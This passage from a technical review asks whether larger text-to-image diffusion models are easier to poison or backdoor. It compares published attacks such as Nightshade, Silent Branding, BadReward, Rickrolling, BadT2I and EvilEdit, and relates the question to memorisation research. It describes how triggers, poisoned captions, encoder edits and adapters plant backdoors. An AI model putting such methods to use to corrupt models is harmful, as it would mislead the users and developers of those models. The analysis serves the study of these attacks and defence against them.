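The averages in the bottom row exaggerate this somewhat. SDXL makes the strongest poison, with an average of 88% on the other three models, and SDXL's own average leaves that poison out. LD-CC makes the weakest, with an average of 76%, and its own average leaves that out. One way to correct for this is to treat each of the twelve rates as a sum,

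$$s_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j, \qquad i \neq j$$

where $m$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the strength of poison made with model $i$, and $b_j$ is the vulnerability of model $j$. A least-squares fit gives adjusted rates of 86.1% for LD-CC, 80.8% for Stable Diffusion 2, 78.1% for SDXL and 85.3% for DeepFloyd IF. The order stays the same, but the distance from top to bottom shrinks from 11 points to 8.

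Shan and colleagues suggest that SDXL's poison is strong because SDXL performs better than the other models and therefore extracts image features that carry over more widely. If they are right, a more capable model helps an attacker make stronger poison, which is different from being easier to attack. The evidence for this comes from only one model out of four.

### Looking for a trend with size

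Shan and colleagues give parameter counts only for Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. They give none for LD-CC, and they don't identify which of the three sizes of DeepFloyd IF they used. Leaving LD-CC out, there are therefore three possible orders:

| If the IF version has | Order from smallest to largest | Success with own poison | Average success with other poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | IF, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL | 90%, 87%, 91% | 85.0%, 80.7%, 76.7% |
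| 900 million | Stable Diffusion 2, IF, SDXL | 87%, 90%, 91% | 80.7%, 85.0%, 76.7% |
| 4.3 billion | Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, IF | 87%, 91%, 90% | 80.7%, 76.7%, 85.0% |

Whichever version the team used, at most one column shows a steady trend. With the 400-million version, larger models are steadily harder to attack with poison from other models. With the 900-million version, larger models are steadily easier to attack with their own poison. With the largest version, neither column has a steady trend. The two columns also disagree for Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, the only pair with known sizes. SDXL's denoiser is three times as large, and success is 4 points higher with the model's own poison but 4 points lower with poison from other models.

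In another of the paper's tests, which covered all four models, the team poisoned art styles such as cubism, then asked for paintings by artists known for those styles without naming the style. With 100 poisoned images, the success rate was 80% on LD-CC, 81% on Stable Diffusion 2, 77% on SDXL and 80% on DeepFloyd IF. With 300, the rates were 96%, 97%, 99% and 99%. SDXL went from the lowest rate to a tie for the highest, so the ranking of models depends on how many poisoned images the attacker uses, though the rates differ by no more than four percentage points in either case.

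Poisoned data can also make a model worse at generating images in general. Shan and colleagues chose nouns at random and added 100 poisoned images for each. With 250 nouns poisoned, SDXL's FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6 and its CLIP score fell from 0.33 to 0.24 (random noise scores 49.4 and 0.20). LD-CC deteriorated as much only when about 500 nouns were poisoned.

SDXL is therefore more fragile than LD-CC by number of poisoned images. But 250 nouns at 100 images each make 25,000 poisoned images, or 20% of the data used to update SDXL. If LD-CC was also trained on 100 poisoned images per noun, its 50,000 poisoned images were less than 5% of its training data. LD-CC is more fragile by poisoning ratio, so this result can support either side of the argument.

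Even a clean trend across these four models would be hard to attribute to size, because they differ in several other ways:

- **Architecture.** DeepFloyd IF works on pixels and the other three on latents. The text encoders differ too.
- **Earlier training.** LD-CC had none. Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF had trained on roughly 600 million LAION images, and SDXL on a larger private collection.
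- **Resolution.** The attack alters pictures at 512 by 512 pixels. DeepFloyd IF's base network draws at 64 by 64, where fine alterations should largely average out. The paper doesn't explain which of IF's networks the team retrained, or what took the place of an image encoder in making its poison.
- **The poison itself.** In the tests with a model's own poison, every model faced different poisoned images. A better generator also produces better typical cats for the attack to aim at, so the strength of the attack may change along with the model.

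The transfer tests avoid the last problem because they use poison from the same source against several models. They are therefore the better evidence on vulnerability. In these tests, the larger of the two models with known sizes was slightly harder to attack.

### Hidden logos in Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX

*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of sizes, up to the 12 billion parameters of FLUX.1 [dev]. To make a model add a company's logo to its pictures unprompted, the attacker edits the logo into training images, for instance on a backpack or a wall, and leaves the captions unchanged. Because the logo appears in many different scenes and no caption mentions it, the model learns to add it to whatever it draws.

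The main version has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor either. Jang and colleagues used eight invented logos and two datasets, one of 3,000 Midjourney images and one of 78 tarot cards. They recorded the logo inclusion rate, the share of 100 generated images in which a detector found the logo. They also recorded the first-attack epoch (FAE), based here on four images per epoch.

The figures for SDXL are identical to those the team reports for training sets in which every image carries the logo, so the comparison between models probably used fully poisoned data throughout:

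| Model | Denoiser parameters | Logo rate, Midjourney | Logo rate, tarot | FAE, Midjourney | FAE, tarot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 860 million | 27.63% | 44.88% | 12.13 | 37.13 |
| SDXL | 2.6 billion | 45.00% | 39.68% | 10.38 | 28.00 |
| FLUX | 12 billion | 23.88% | 33.88% | 11.00 | 76.75 |

On the tarot cards, the logo rate fell steadily as the models got larger. On the Midjourney images, it rose from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL. FLUX, the largest model, had the lowest rate on both datasets, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were easier to poison.

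Jang and colleagues warn against comparing the rows directly, because the models differ in architecture and resolution. The sample is also only eight logos, so the worst-case standard error for the 21-point gap between SDXL and FLUX on Midjourney images is about 23 points. The models were probably all tested on the same logos, which would make the comparison more precise, but the gap could still be due to a few logos that happened to suit SDXL.

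The detector could also undercount logos in FLUX's pictures. Jang and colleagues observe that better models blend the logo into the picture more clearly and naturally, and they say their detector can miss heavily stylised logos. If FLUX redraws a logo in the style of the scene more often than the other two models do, its real rate is higher than 23.88%. Human judges agreed with the detector 85% of the time, but they looked only at pictures in which it had found a logo, so their check gives no estimate of how many logos it missed.

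The method of making the poison may favour SDXL, because the team used SDXL to paint the logos into the training images. (They designed the invented logos with FLUX, which might have helped FLUX, though its rates suggest that any such help was small.)

The tarot results for FLUX are also odd. The team describes measuring the logo rate after 50 epochs, yet FLUX's average first success comes at epoch 76.75. A model that adds the logo to 34% of its images has an 81% chance of producing at least one image with the logo in a batch of four, so FLUX should normally have succeeded well before epoch 77. Either FLUX trained for longer than the other models before the team measured its rate, or the single prompt used for the FAE was unusually hard for it. Until that is clear, the late FAE is poor evidence that FLUX resists the attack.

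A variant with a trigger is closer to a true backdoor. In this variant, the attacker added the phrase "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned images only. With 5% of the training images poisoned, SDXL included the logo in 45.5% of images made with that phrase. Without the trigger, SDXL reached 45% only when every training image was poisoned. The paper reports trigger results only for SDXL, so they can't show whether model size affects this variant.

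Jang and colleagues also tested Nightshade for the same purpose and report less favourable results than the original paper. They found that it works when all the poisoned images target one fixed image, which the model then reproduces whatever else the prompt asks for. When they used a variety of cat pictures as targets, the real content of the training images dominated and the effect faded. Shan and colleagues, however, used a different generated picture as the target for each poisoned image and still found high success rates. Jang and colleagues give examples but no success rates, so their finding is more a reason to repeat the Nightshade experiments than a refutation of them.

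### Poison that works on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not on SDXL

The clearest difference between a smaller and a larger model comes from a study of protective poisons, which are changes artists can make to their pictures so that a model fails to learn from them. In *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested six of these poisons against textual inversion, a way of teaching a model a new object from a handful of pictures. Textual inversion trains only a single new vector, which acts as a made-up word for the object, and leaves the denoiser and text encoder unchanged.

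They photographed ten unusual objects, five times each, and made all the poisoned pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5. To measure the damage, they used an image-recognition network to score how closely the generated pictures resembled the real object. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, the average similarity was 0.44 after training on clean pictures and 0.18 after training on poisoned ones.

The same poisoned pictures also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They did about as much damage to a version that predicts noise as to 1.5, and somewhat less to a version that predicts a mixture of noise and image. But most of the pictures had no effect on SDXL. Taken alone, this suggests that a larger model can resist poison that damages a smaller one.

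Size is only one of several possible explanations, and Styborski and colleagues write that they are uncertain of the cause. They also trained SDXL for 500 updates that each combined five smaller steps, compared with 2,500 updates for the other additional models. With fewer updates, the poison might distort the new word less.

The image encoder is another possible explanation. All six kinds of poison rely on how Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder represents a picture, and Stability AI trained a new encoder for SDXL. An alteration that badly distorts one encoder's representation of a picture may have little effect on another's. A different encoder doesn't always protect a model, though. Nightshade poison made with Stable Diffusion 2 still had a 78% success rate on SDXL. The attacks have different aims, and Nightshade used 200 coordinated images while textual inversion used five, so Nightshade may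 have been strong enough to work even if the transfer weakened it.

The existing experiment can't separate these explanations. Doing so would require making the protective poison with SDXL and then using it on SDXL. If the poison worked, SDXL would be about as vulnerable as its predecessors, and the original result would be a failure of transfer between models. If it didn't work, the larger model would have some resistance of its own.

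The choice of training method can matter as much as the choice of model. Styborski and colleagues also tested the poison on LoRA and CustomDiffusion, two other ways of teaching Stable Diffusion 1.5 a new object. LoRA trains a small set of add-on weights, and most of the poison was only moderately effective against it. CustomDiffusion retrains the layers that connect text to image. The poison had almost no effect on its standard form, which crops and rescales the training pictures. All of these results come from one model with 860 million parameters, yet they range from severe damage to almost none.

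### Newer training stages and commercial systems

Recent models go through a training stage that older ones lacked, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can also change the effect of poisoned data. In RLHF, people choose the better of two generated pictures, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao et al., 2025) surveyed 14 image generators released since mid-2023. Developers had not reported using RLHF for any of those released before August 2025, but they had used it for every later model with a public technical report.

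Clean RLHF may remove some of the poison from earlier stages. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on poisoned data so that requests for a "joker" produced pictures of Donald Trump. They then gave the model RLHF on clean data with a variety of joker prompts, and the effect of the poison faded as this training went on. Ordinary further training can be much less effective. When Shan and colleagues trained a poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 on another 200,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. But a developer who didn't suspect "joker" would have no reason to concentrate RLHF on that word, as Duan and colleagues did.

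RLHF also gives attackers a new way to plant a backdoor. In Duan and colleagues' own attack, BadReward, the attacker adds pairs of ordinary-looking pictures to the preference data, having altered the preferred picture in each pair so that an image encoder detects features of the attacker's target in it. Training on these preferences teaches the generator to draw the target when the prompt contains a trigger, which makes the attack a backdoor. Duan and colleagues report success rates of up to 96.88% across tests on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. This maximum over many settings shows that the attack can work on recent models, but not which of the two is easier to attack.

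In these comparisons, the researchers attacked open models they could retrain themselves. Each comparison also leaves out some models. Jang and colleagues cover Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX but not Stable Diffusion 3, while Duan and colleagues cover SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. *Customization under Fire* (2026) uses eight popular community models and includes Nightshade among the attacks it compares, but its own attack distributes poisoned LoRA add-ons, so the attacker controls the training instead of only adding data.

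There is even less evidence for commercial systems. Shan and colleagues' paper on Nightshade doesn't report damage to any company's model. They told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the attack before publishing it. They also released Nightshade as a free application, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days, which shows that many artists wanted the tool.

Whether such damage is likely depends partly on how well companies clean their data. In Shan and colleagues' tests, a filter that compares captions with pictures caught 89% of the simple mislabelled images but only 47% of the Nightshade images, and removing those lowered the attack's success by less than 4%. Replacing all captions with machine-written ones lowered it by less than 6% on both LD-CC and SDXL, because the captioning model still labelled an altered picture of a dog "dog". These were the standard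 tools of 2023, and the team notes that a developer could build a filter to catch Nightshade. A company that did so, or that collected few of the altered images, might never see an effect, whatever the size of its model.

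## Attacks by someone who controls the training or the weights

An attacker who trains or edits a model can choose which part to change and how long to keep changing it. Size could matter because a larger model may take more computing to change and have more parts that must be changed together. The attack success rate is a poor measure of either effect, because many of these attacks succeed almost every time on the small models that researchers usually test. When researchers ran the same attack on several models, the newer models were mostly as hard to backdoor as the older ones, or harder.

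### Four points of entry

*Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) describes an attack that changes only the text encoder. The attacker trains a copy of the encoder so that a prompt containing the trigger produces the vectors the original encoder would produce for a prompt of the attacker's choice, while ordinary prompts keep their usual vectors. When the trigger is present, the denoiser therefore draws the attacker's prompt. When Lin and colleagues ran this attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for BackdoorDM, 96.8% of triggered prompts about dogs produced cats. The attack leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the denoiser's size should matter only if it affects how well the model draws the target.

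Other attacks change the denoiser. BadT2I trains it to respond to a triggered prompt as an unmodified copy of the model would respond to the attacker's prompt. In Lin and colleagues' runs, BadT2I added a patch to the corner of the image 99.6% of the time but turned dogs into cats only 40.3% of the time. VillanDiffusion changes the training loss so that the trigger produces one fixed image. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that VillanDiffusion succeeded 99.5% of the time on version 1.4.

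Huang and colleagues used personalisation, which normally teaches a model a new object from a few pictures, as a backdoor attack. The attacker supplies pictures of the wrong object, so that a phrase containing "dog" comes to mean a particular cat. With six pictures, Lin and colleagues got a success rate of 88.7% using textual inversion, which learns only a new word vector, and 51.3% using DreamBooth, which retrains the denoiser.

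EvilEdit needs no training images. It calculates new weights for the cross-attention layers so that the trigger's vectors have the effect that the target's vectors had before the edit. In Lin and colleagues' run, the attack took 17 seconds and had a success rate of 61.1%.

### Why near-perfect success hides the effect of size

Zhang and colleagues compared four existing attacks with their own, which alters the text encoder, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then trained each backdoored model's text encoder on clean captioned images to see how much of the backdoor survived:

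| Attack | Success before clean training | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 97.25% | 96.25% | 94.50% | 93.75% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.50% | 98.50% | 96.00% | 71.25% |
| EvilEdit | 75.75% | 65.75% | 34.75% | 12.25% |
| BadT2I | 65.50% | 64.00% | 12.00% | 12.00% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | 97.50% | 96.25% | 89.50% | 85.50% |

Before the clean training, three of the five attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time. Even if a larger model were much easier to backdoor with Rickrolling, its success rate could be at most 2.75 points higher. A different choice of targets could easily produce a gap of that size, because each rate was measured on only four backdoors with 100 prompts each.

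Because of this ceiling, these attacks can hardly show that a larger model is easier to backdoor, though they can show that it is harder. A success rate of 97% can rise by at most three points on a larger model, but it can fall much further.

The success rates of EvilEdit and BadT2I leave room for an increase, but they depend heavily on who runs the test. For EvilEdit, Zhang and colleagues report 75.75% on version 1.4. On version 1.5, which is the same size, Lin and colleagues report 61.1% when GPT-4o judged the pictures and 37.1% when an image classifier did. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% on version 1.5. The results for version 1.5 differ by more than 60 points, so rates from different papers are no better a basis for comparing models here than they were for SilentBadDiffusion.

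The training time needed to reach a fixed success rate would be a better measure, because it can keep falling after the final success rate has reached its limit.

### How long the backdoor survives

Measuring survival under clean training also avoids the ceiling, because backdoors that start with nearly the same success rate can decay at very different speeds. Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion began about two points apart and ended more than 22 points apart. Researchers could compare model sizes in the same way by planting equally successful backdoors in a small and a large model. Zhang and colleagues used only version 1.4, so their results don't show whether size affects survival.

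The clean training was also unusual because it changed the text encoder. It ran for 500 steps of 16 images each, or 8,000 images. Ordinary fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion often freezes the text encoder, which would leave Rickrolling's backdoor unchanged.

EvilEdit and BadT2I put their backdoors in the denoiser. These backdoors faded fastest, even though the clean training changed the encoder and left the denoiser alone. A plausible explanation is that the denoiser had learned to respond to particular vectors, and the retrained encoder produced slightly different ones for the trigger. If so, the backdoor was still in the denoiser's weights but no longer received the input it had been trained on. Clean training of the denoiser could give a different ranking.

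### Eight attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0

BackdoorDM contains the broadest comparison between versions. Lin and colleagues ran eight variants of these attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Attack | Attacker's goal | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Add a patch | 99.6% | 67.7% | −31.9 |
| Rickrolling | Replace an object | 96.8% | 83.7% | −13.1 |
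| BadT2I | Replace an object | 40.3% | 8.3% | −32.0 |
| Personalisation, textual inversion | Replace an object | 88.7% | 67.7% | −21.0 |
| Personalisation, DreamBooth | Replace an object | 51.3% | 4.4% | −46.9 |
| EvilEdit | Replace an object | 61.1% | 52.6% | −8.5 |
| Rickrolling | Change the style | 96.3% | 95.5% | −0.8 |
| BadT2I | Change the style | 91.3% | 89.8% | −1.5 |

All eight rates fell, by an average of 19.5 points. The 100% ceiling can't explain this, because three of the attacks started between 40% and 61% and could have risen much further.

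Lin and colleagues suggest that version 2.0 is harder to attack because more diverse training data made it more capable and robust. Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper claims the opposite. The benchmark gives some support for ranking 2.0 as more capable, because the backdoored 2.0 models drew the requested content more accurately in seven of the eight cases on prompts without the trigger.

The text encoder and the training data changed between the two versions, so either could explain the difference. The size of the denoiser can't, since it is almost the same in both. The attack settings may also matter, because the benchmark lists only one set of training settings for each attack. If those settings suited version 1.5 better, version 2.0 would look more resistant than it is, since an attacker who controls the training could adjust them. The two attacks that nearly stopped working on version 2.0,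 DreamBooth and BadT2I's object replacement, both depend on retraining the denoiser for a fixed number of steps.

Some of the published figures may also be wrong. On version 2.0, BadT2I's patch attack and textual inversion have the same success rate (67.7%) and the same rate of preserving the rest of the picture (67.09%). Their rates on version 1.5 differ widely, so one row may be a copy of the other. Without those two rows, the average fall is still 17.1 points. The comparison leaves out the benchmark's one data-only attack, so it doesn't test the 2024 claim directly.

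Lin and colleagues also tested simpler diffusion models that take no prompt, with a trigger pattern in the starting noise. They measured the average squared difference between the output and the attacker's target image, so a lower error means a more successful attack. For the BadDiffusion attack, the error was 0.02 with the standard sampler (the procedure that removes noise step by step) and 0.36 with a faster sampler, DDIM. VillanDiffusion's error rose from 0.03 to 0.14 with each of three other samplers, while that of a third attack, TrojDiff, stayed at 0.07. The benchmark lists no extra attack time for these runs, so they apparently reused the same backdoored weights. If the sampler alone can change the error this much, comparisons between models need to keep it fixed.

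VillanDiffusion had an error of 0.11 on NCSN, a different type of diffusion model, even with 98% of the training data poisoned instead of 10%. Both attacks also did worse on larger pictures. With half the training data poisoned, BadDiffusion reproduced its target almost perfectly on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels (an error of 0.0000045) but had an error of 0.26 on faces at 256 by 256. VillanDiffusion's error rose from 0.0000029 to 0.35. This may be because larger pictures usually require a larger network, or because the face models also trained with a learning rate ten times lower, batches of 4 images instead of 128, and a different trigger. Lin and colleagues think longer training might have made the attacks work.

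### Text encoders from 123 million to 5.6 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues tested text-encoder attacks across a much wider range of sizes. They ran a Rickrolling-style attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has one text encoder, on SDXL, which has two, and on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which has three. They trained either all the weights of the encoders or only LoRA add-ons, also called low-rank adapters. Each cell gives the success rate for full training first and for adapters second:

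| Model | Text encoder parameters | Replace the whole image | Replace an object | Change the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 123 million | 98% / 98% | 99% / 100% | 98% / 97% |
| SDXL | 818 million | 90% / 94% | 98% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 5.58 billion | 98% / 99% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 100% |

The largest system's encoders have 45 times as many parameters as the smallest system's encoder, but the success rates barely differ. The lowest rate, 90% on SDXL, is only weak evidence that SDXL is harder to backdoor. If it comes from about 50 images, one for each test caption, the gap from 98% is four images, or about 1.6 standard errors. The rates for the two older models also come from a single target per goal, while those for Stable Diffusion 3 are averages over several targets.

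Two attacks that don't retrain the text encoder did much worse on SDXL. The success rate for object replacement fell from 92% on version 1.5 to 6% on SDXL with personalisation, and from 100% to 46% with EvilEdit. These are the largest drops between a smaller and a larger denoiser for this kind of attacker, but they may reflect how Chen and colleagues adapted the attacks. Their table lists the same number of altered parameters for both models, 860 million for personalisation and 19.3 million for EvilEdit, although 860 million parameters make up the entire denoiser of version 1.5 and only a third of SDXL's. The matching counts may be a copying error, but they leave it unclear what the attacks changed in SDXL.

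EvilEdit has a more specific disadvantage on SDXL. Podell and colleagues explain that SDXL's denoiser also receives a summary of the whole prompt by a route outside cross-attention. Editing the cross-attention layers leaves that route intact, so the denoiser could still receive a clean signal for "dog". Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the drop. If it does, a larger model without the extra route would not have the same resistance.

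### Stable Diffusion 3 and its three encoders

Stable Diffusion 3 combines the outputs of three text encoders: CLIP-L (123 million parameters), CLIP-G (695 million) and T5-XXL (about 4.8 billion). An attacker might tamper with only one of them, because people often download encoders as separate, interchangeable parts. Chen and colleagues backdoored each encoder independently, then generated images with all seven combinations of backdoored and clean encoders.

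They tried four goals: replacing the whole image, replacing a dog with something else, changing the style, and changing an action, such as turning "pointing" into "holding". For each goal they looked for the smallest set of encoders that worked as well as attacking all three:

| Goal | Smallest sufficient set | Success with full training of that set | Success with adapters | Parameters trained with adapters |
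|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole image | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 11.40 million (0.20%) |
| Replace an object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.32 million (0.11%) |
| Change the style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 8.06 million (0.14%) |
| Change an action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 8.06 million (0.14%) |

The percentages in the last column are shares of all the parameters in the three encoders.

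Extra text encoders can make some attacks harder. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, backdooring the only text encoder is enough to replace the whole image. In Stable Diffusion 3, no single encoder is enough, apparently because the clean encoders still convey the user's real request. The full effect requires backdooring all three encoders, but backdooring only the two CLIP encoders still replaced the whole image 70% of the time, and combinations that included T5-XXL also did well.

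This protection works against an attacker who supplies one encoder to a user who gets the other two elsewhere. Someone who publishes the complete model can backdoor all three, so the extra encoders only add work. The protection could also disappear if a user switched off T5-XXL to save memory, as Esser and colleagues did in their tests of image quality. An attacker who had compromised both CLIP encoders would then control every encoder still in use, although Chen and colleagues don't report testing this.

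The largest encoder, T5-XXL, wasn't the most useful to backdoor for every goal. CLIP-G has about a seventh as many parameters, but backdooring it alone was enough to replace an object every time. The number of encoders and how the denoiser combines them seem to matter more here than their size.

Changing an action succeeded only about 76% of the time, even with all three text encoders backdoored. Chen and colleagues suggest that how a person and an animal interact in an image depends partly on the denoiser, not just on the text vectors. A denoiser that draws interactions better might therefore raise the attack success rate with the same backdoored encoders. To check this, one would need to know how often the clean model draws a person holding a dog when a user asks for it directly. If that rate is also about 76%, the attack already works as well as the model allows.

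### Does a larger model cost more to backdoor?

Adapters explain how so few trained parameters can be enough. Full training changes a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, which has $d^2$ entries. A low-rank adapter leaves $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ is a small number that the attacker chooses. Only $2rd$ entries need training, which is $2r/d$ of the $d^2$ entries in the full matrix. If $d$ doubles and $r$ stays the same, this share halves.

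Chen and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. Their adapters for replacing the whole image had 1.74 million parameters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 11.40 million for Stable Diffusion 3, less than a sevenfold increase, while the encoders grew 45-fold. The adapter for T5-XXL was only about half the size of the one for CLIP-G.

The number of trained parameters understates how much computing an attack needs, because the computer must still hold the frozen weights in memory and run every example through them. The *BadBlocks* attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains 18 million parameters, about 2% as many as BadT2I, but needs 30% as much memory and 19% as much time per pass over the data. Backdooring a larger model with adapters may therefore take more computing, even if the attacker trains hardly any more parameters.

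Success rates also don't measure the damage a backdoor does to ordinary prompts. Chen and colleagues found almost no such damage when they tested captions of everyday scenes. But Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, argue that averages over such general prompts can hide damage to prompts related to the backdoor's target. They put a Rickrolling backdoor for black-and-white pictures into the text encoder of version 1.4, and the model then failed some ordinary requests for black-and-white pictures. The encoder's vectors shifted 9.4 times as much for prompts about that style as for unrelated prompts. When the target was a dog, the ratio was 1.5. An attack on a large encoder might do more or less of this damage than an attack on a small one, even if both had a success rate of 99%.

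### The most sensitive parts of the denoiser

Wu and colleagues also investigated which parts of the denoiser an attacker needs to change. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its internal picture and then enlarges it again in several stages, called upsampling blocks. Training only parts of the last upsampling block was enough to implant the backdoor. The attack succeeded 99.95% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 99.82% on version 2.1 and 99.97% on Realistic Vision 4.0, a community model. Because all three rates are close to 100%, we can't conclude anything from them about the effect of model size.

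The sensitive block contains three kinds of layer. Normalisation layers rescale the numbers passing through the network, ResNet layers process the image features, and transformer layers bring in the text. Training only one kind did not implant the backdoor. The paper is inconsistent about the smallest combination that works. According to the main text, normalisation and transformer layers are enough, though image quality suffers somewhat. According to a figure caption, at least the ResNet and transformer layers are needed. Both versions include the transformer layers, although the normalisation layers had changed the most in fully backdoored denoisers.

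Training more blocks did not reliably strengthen the backdoor, and training too many weakened it, so giving the attack more parameters to train isn't always an advantage, at least within one model. When only a single block was trained and less than 10% of the training data was poisoned, the model still produced the attacker's image but reproduced fine detail poorly, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the block's limited capacity.

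### Diffusion transformers

The finding about upsampling blocks doesn't carry over directly to Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, because their denoisers are transformers, which keep the internal representation of the image at one size and have no such blocks. An attacker would have to find the sensitive layers again, and those layers could make up a larger or smaller share of the network.

Evidence for FLUX is thinner than for Stable Diffusion 3. Chen and colleagues describe TWIST, a 2025 attack that edits the weights of a text encoder. The attack turned dogs into cats by changing just one of FLUX's two text encoders, such as T5-XXL. They don't give its success rate on FLUX, and they could not rerun it because its code is not public. The result suggests that a very large denoiser offers little protection when the attacker goes through the text encoder. It doesn't show how hard it would be to plant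 a backdoor in the denoiser itself.

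## Model size and memorisation in controlled experiments

Released models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Research on memorisation, where a model reproduces training images or parts of them instead of generating new ones, comes closer to doing so. Several teams trained the same kind of denoiser at different sizes on the same images, although none of these training sets contained poison. In most of their experiments, larger denoisers copied more of the training set or began copying sooner.

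Applying these results to backdoors requires assuming that a data-only attack works when the model retains a few unusual training examples. If so, anything that makes a model retain examples more readily also makes it easier to backdoor. SilentBadDiffusion fits this assumption fairly well, since the denoiser has to retain the content of about six pictures for each phrase. The evidence below for the assumption is mixed.

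### Why a perfect denoiser would only copy

A denoiser that minimised its training loss completely would never draw anything new. Suppose the training set has $n$ images with latents $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and the denoiser has unlimited capacity and training time. Given the noisy mixture $z_t$, its best estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images:

$$\hat z(z_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, z_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

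The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are largest for the images closest to the mixture. At high noise, many images have similar weights and the average is blurry. As the noise decreases, $1-\bar\alpha_t$ approaches zero and the nearest training image has almost all the weight, so generation produces a copy of that image.

Real models produce new pictures because they don't reach this optimum. They may have too few parameters to represent the formula for so many images, or their training may end too early. Model size could affect both how well a model can represent the formula and how close it gets before training ends.

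When the denoiser also receives a caption, the average covers only the training images with that caption. If a trigger phrase appears only in the attacker's captions, the average for those captions covers only poisoned images, and a perfect denoiser would copy them whatever else the training set contained. This is a good theoretical reason to link backdoors to memorisation, although real denoisers are far from perfect.

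### Width, depth and the number of images

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, measured how many images a diffusion model can memorise. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, and counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A standard model trained on all 50,000 images produced no copies. When they trained on only 1,000 images for 40,000 passes, ten times the usual length, more than 90% of the outputs were copies.

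To compare models, they measured the size limit below which a training set still leads to at least 90% of the outputs being copies. They made the denoiser wider by giving each layer more channels, or deeper by adding layers. When they raised the width setting from 128 to 320, the limit rose steadily from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. When they raised the number of blocks at each resolution from 2 to 12, the limit rose until there were 6 blocks and then fell.

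The parameter count alone doesn't determine how much a model memorises. The widest model had 219 million parameters, about six times as many as the narrowest, and its limit was about five times as high. The deepest model had 138 million parameters, about four times as many as the shallowest, but its limit was between 1,000 and 2,000 images. Gu and colleagues note that training can fail when the network becomes deeper still, so the deep models may have memorised less because they were harder to train, not because they had less capacity.

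Resolution mattered about as much as width. The limit was about 1,000 images at 32 by 32 pixels, slightly over 4,000 at 16 by 16, and about 8,000 at 8 by 8. Newer image generators tend to be larger and to produce larger images, and these changes would have opposite effects on memorisation.

These experiments used no captions, but Gu and colleagues also trained the model with a random label for each image. More than 65% of the outputs were then copies, even with all 50,000 images in the training set. The formula above suggests that this happens because a label narrows the set of images the denoiser has to average over, even if it describes nothing in them. A trigger phrase does the same for poisoned images, so experiments without text may understate how easily a text-to-image model memorises them.

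### When copying begins

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) studied when memorisation starts. They trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 greyscale photographs of faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. The networks had base widths of 16, 32 and 64, which gave them about 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. At intervals during training, the team generated 10,000 pictures, measured their quality with FID, and counted copies using the same one-third rule.

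The models first learned to draw new faces and only later began to copy. At width 32, picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many images the training set had. Copying began after about 300 steps for every image in the training set, so a set twice as large took twice as long. Across the three widths, the two times followed

$$\tau_{\text{gen}} \propto \frac{1}{W}, \qquad \tau_{\text{mem}} \propto \frac{n}{W}$$

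where $\tau_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of steps until the pictures are good, $\tau_{\text{mem}}$ is the number until copying begins, $W$ is the width and $n$ is the number of training images.

The published figures put $\tau_{\text{gen}}$ at roughly $3{,}000{,}000/W$ and $\tau_{\text{mem}}$ at roughly $9{,}600\,n/W$, which gives these examples:

| Width | Training images | Steps until pictures are good | Steps until copying begins |
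|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,048 | 188,000 | 1,230,000 |
| 64 | 2,048 | 47,000 | 307,000 |
| 64 | 8,192 | 47,000 | 1,230,000 |

A network four times as wide starts copying its training data after a quarter of the training time. If the training set is also four times as large, copying starts at exactly the same time as before.

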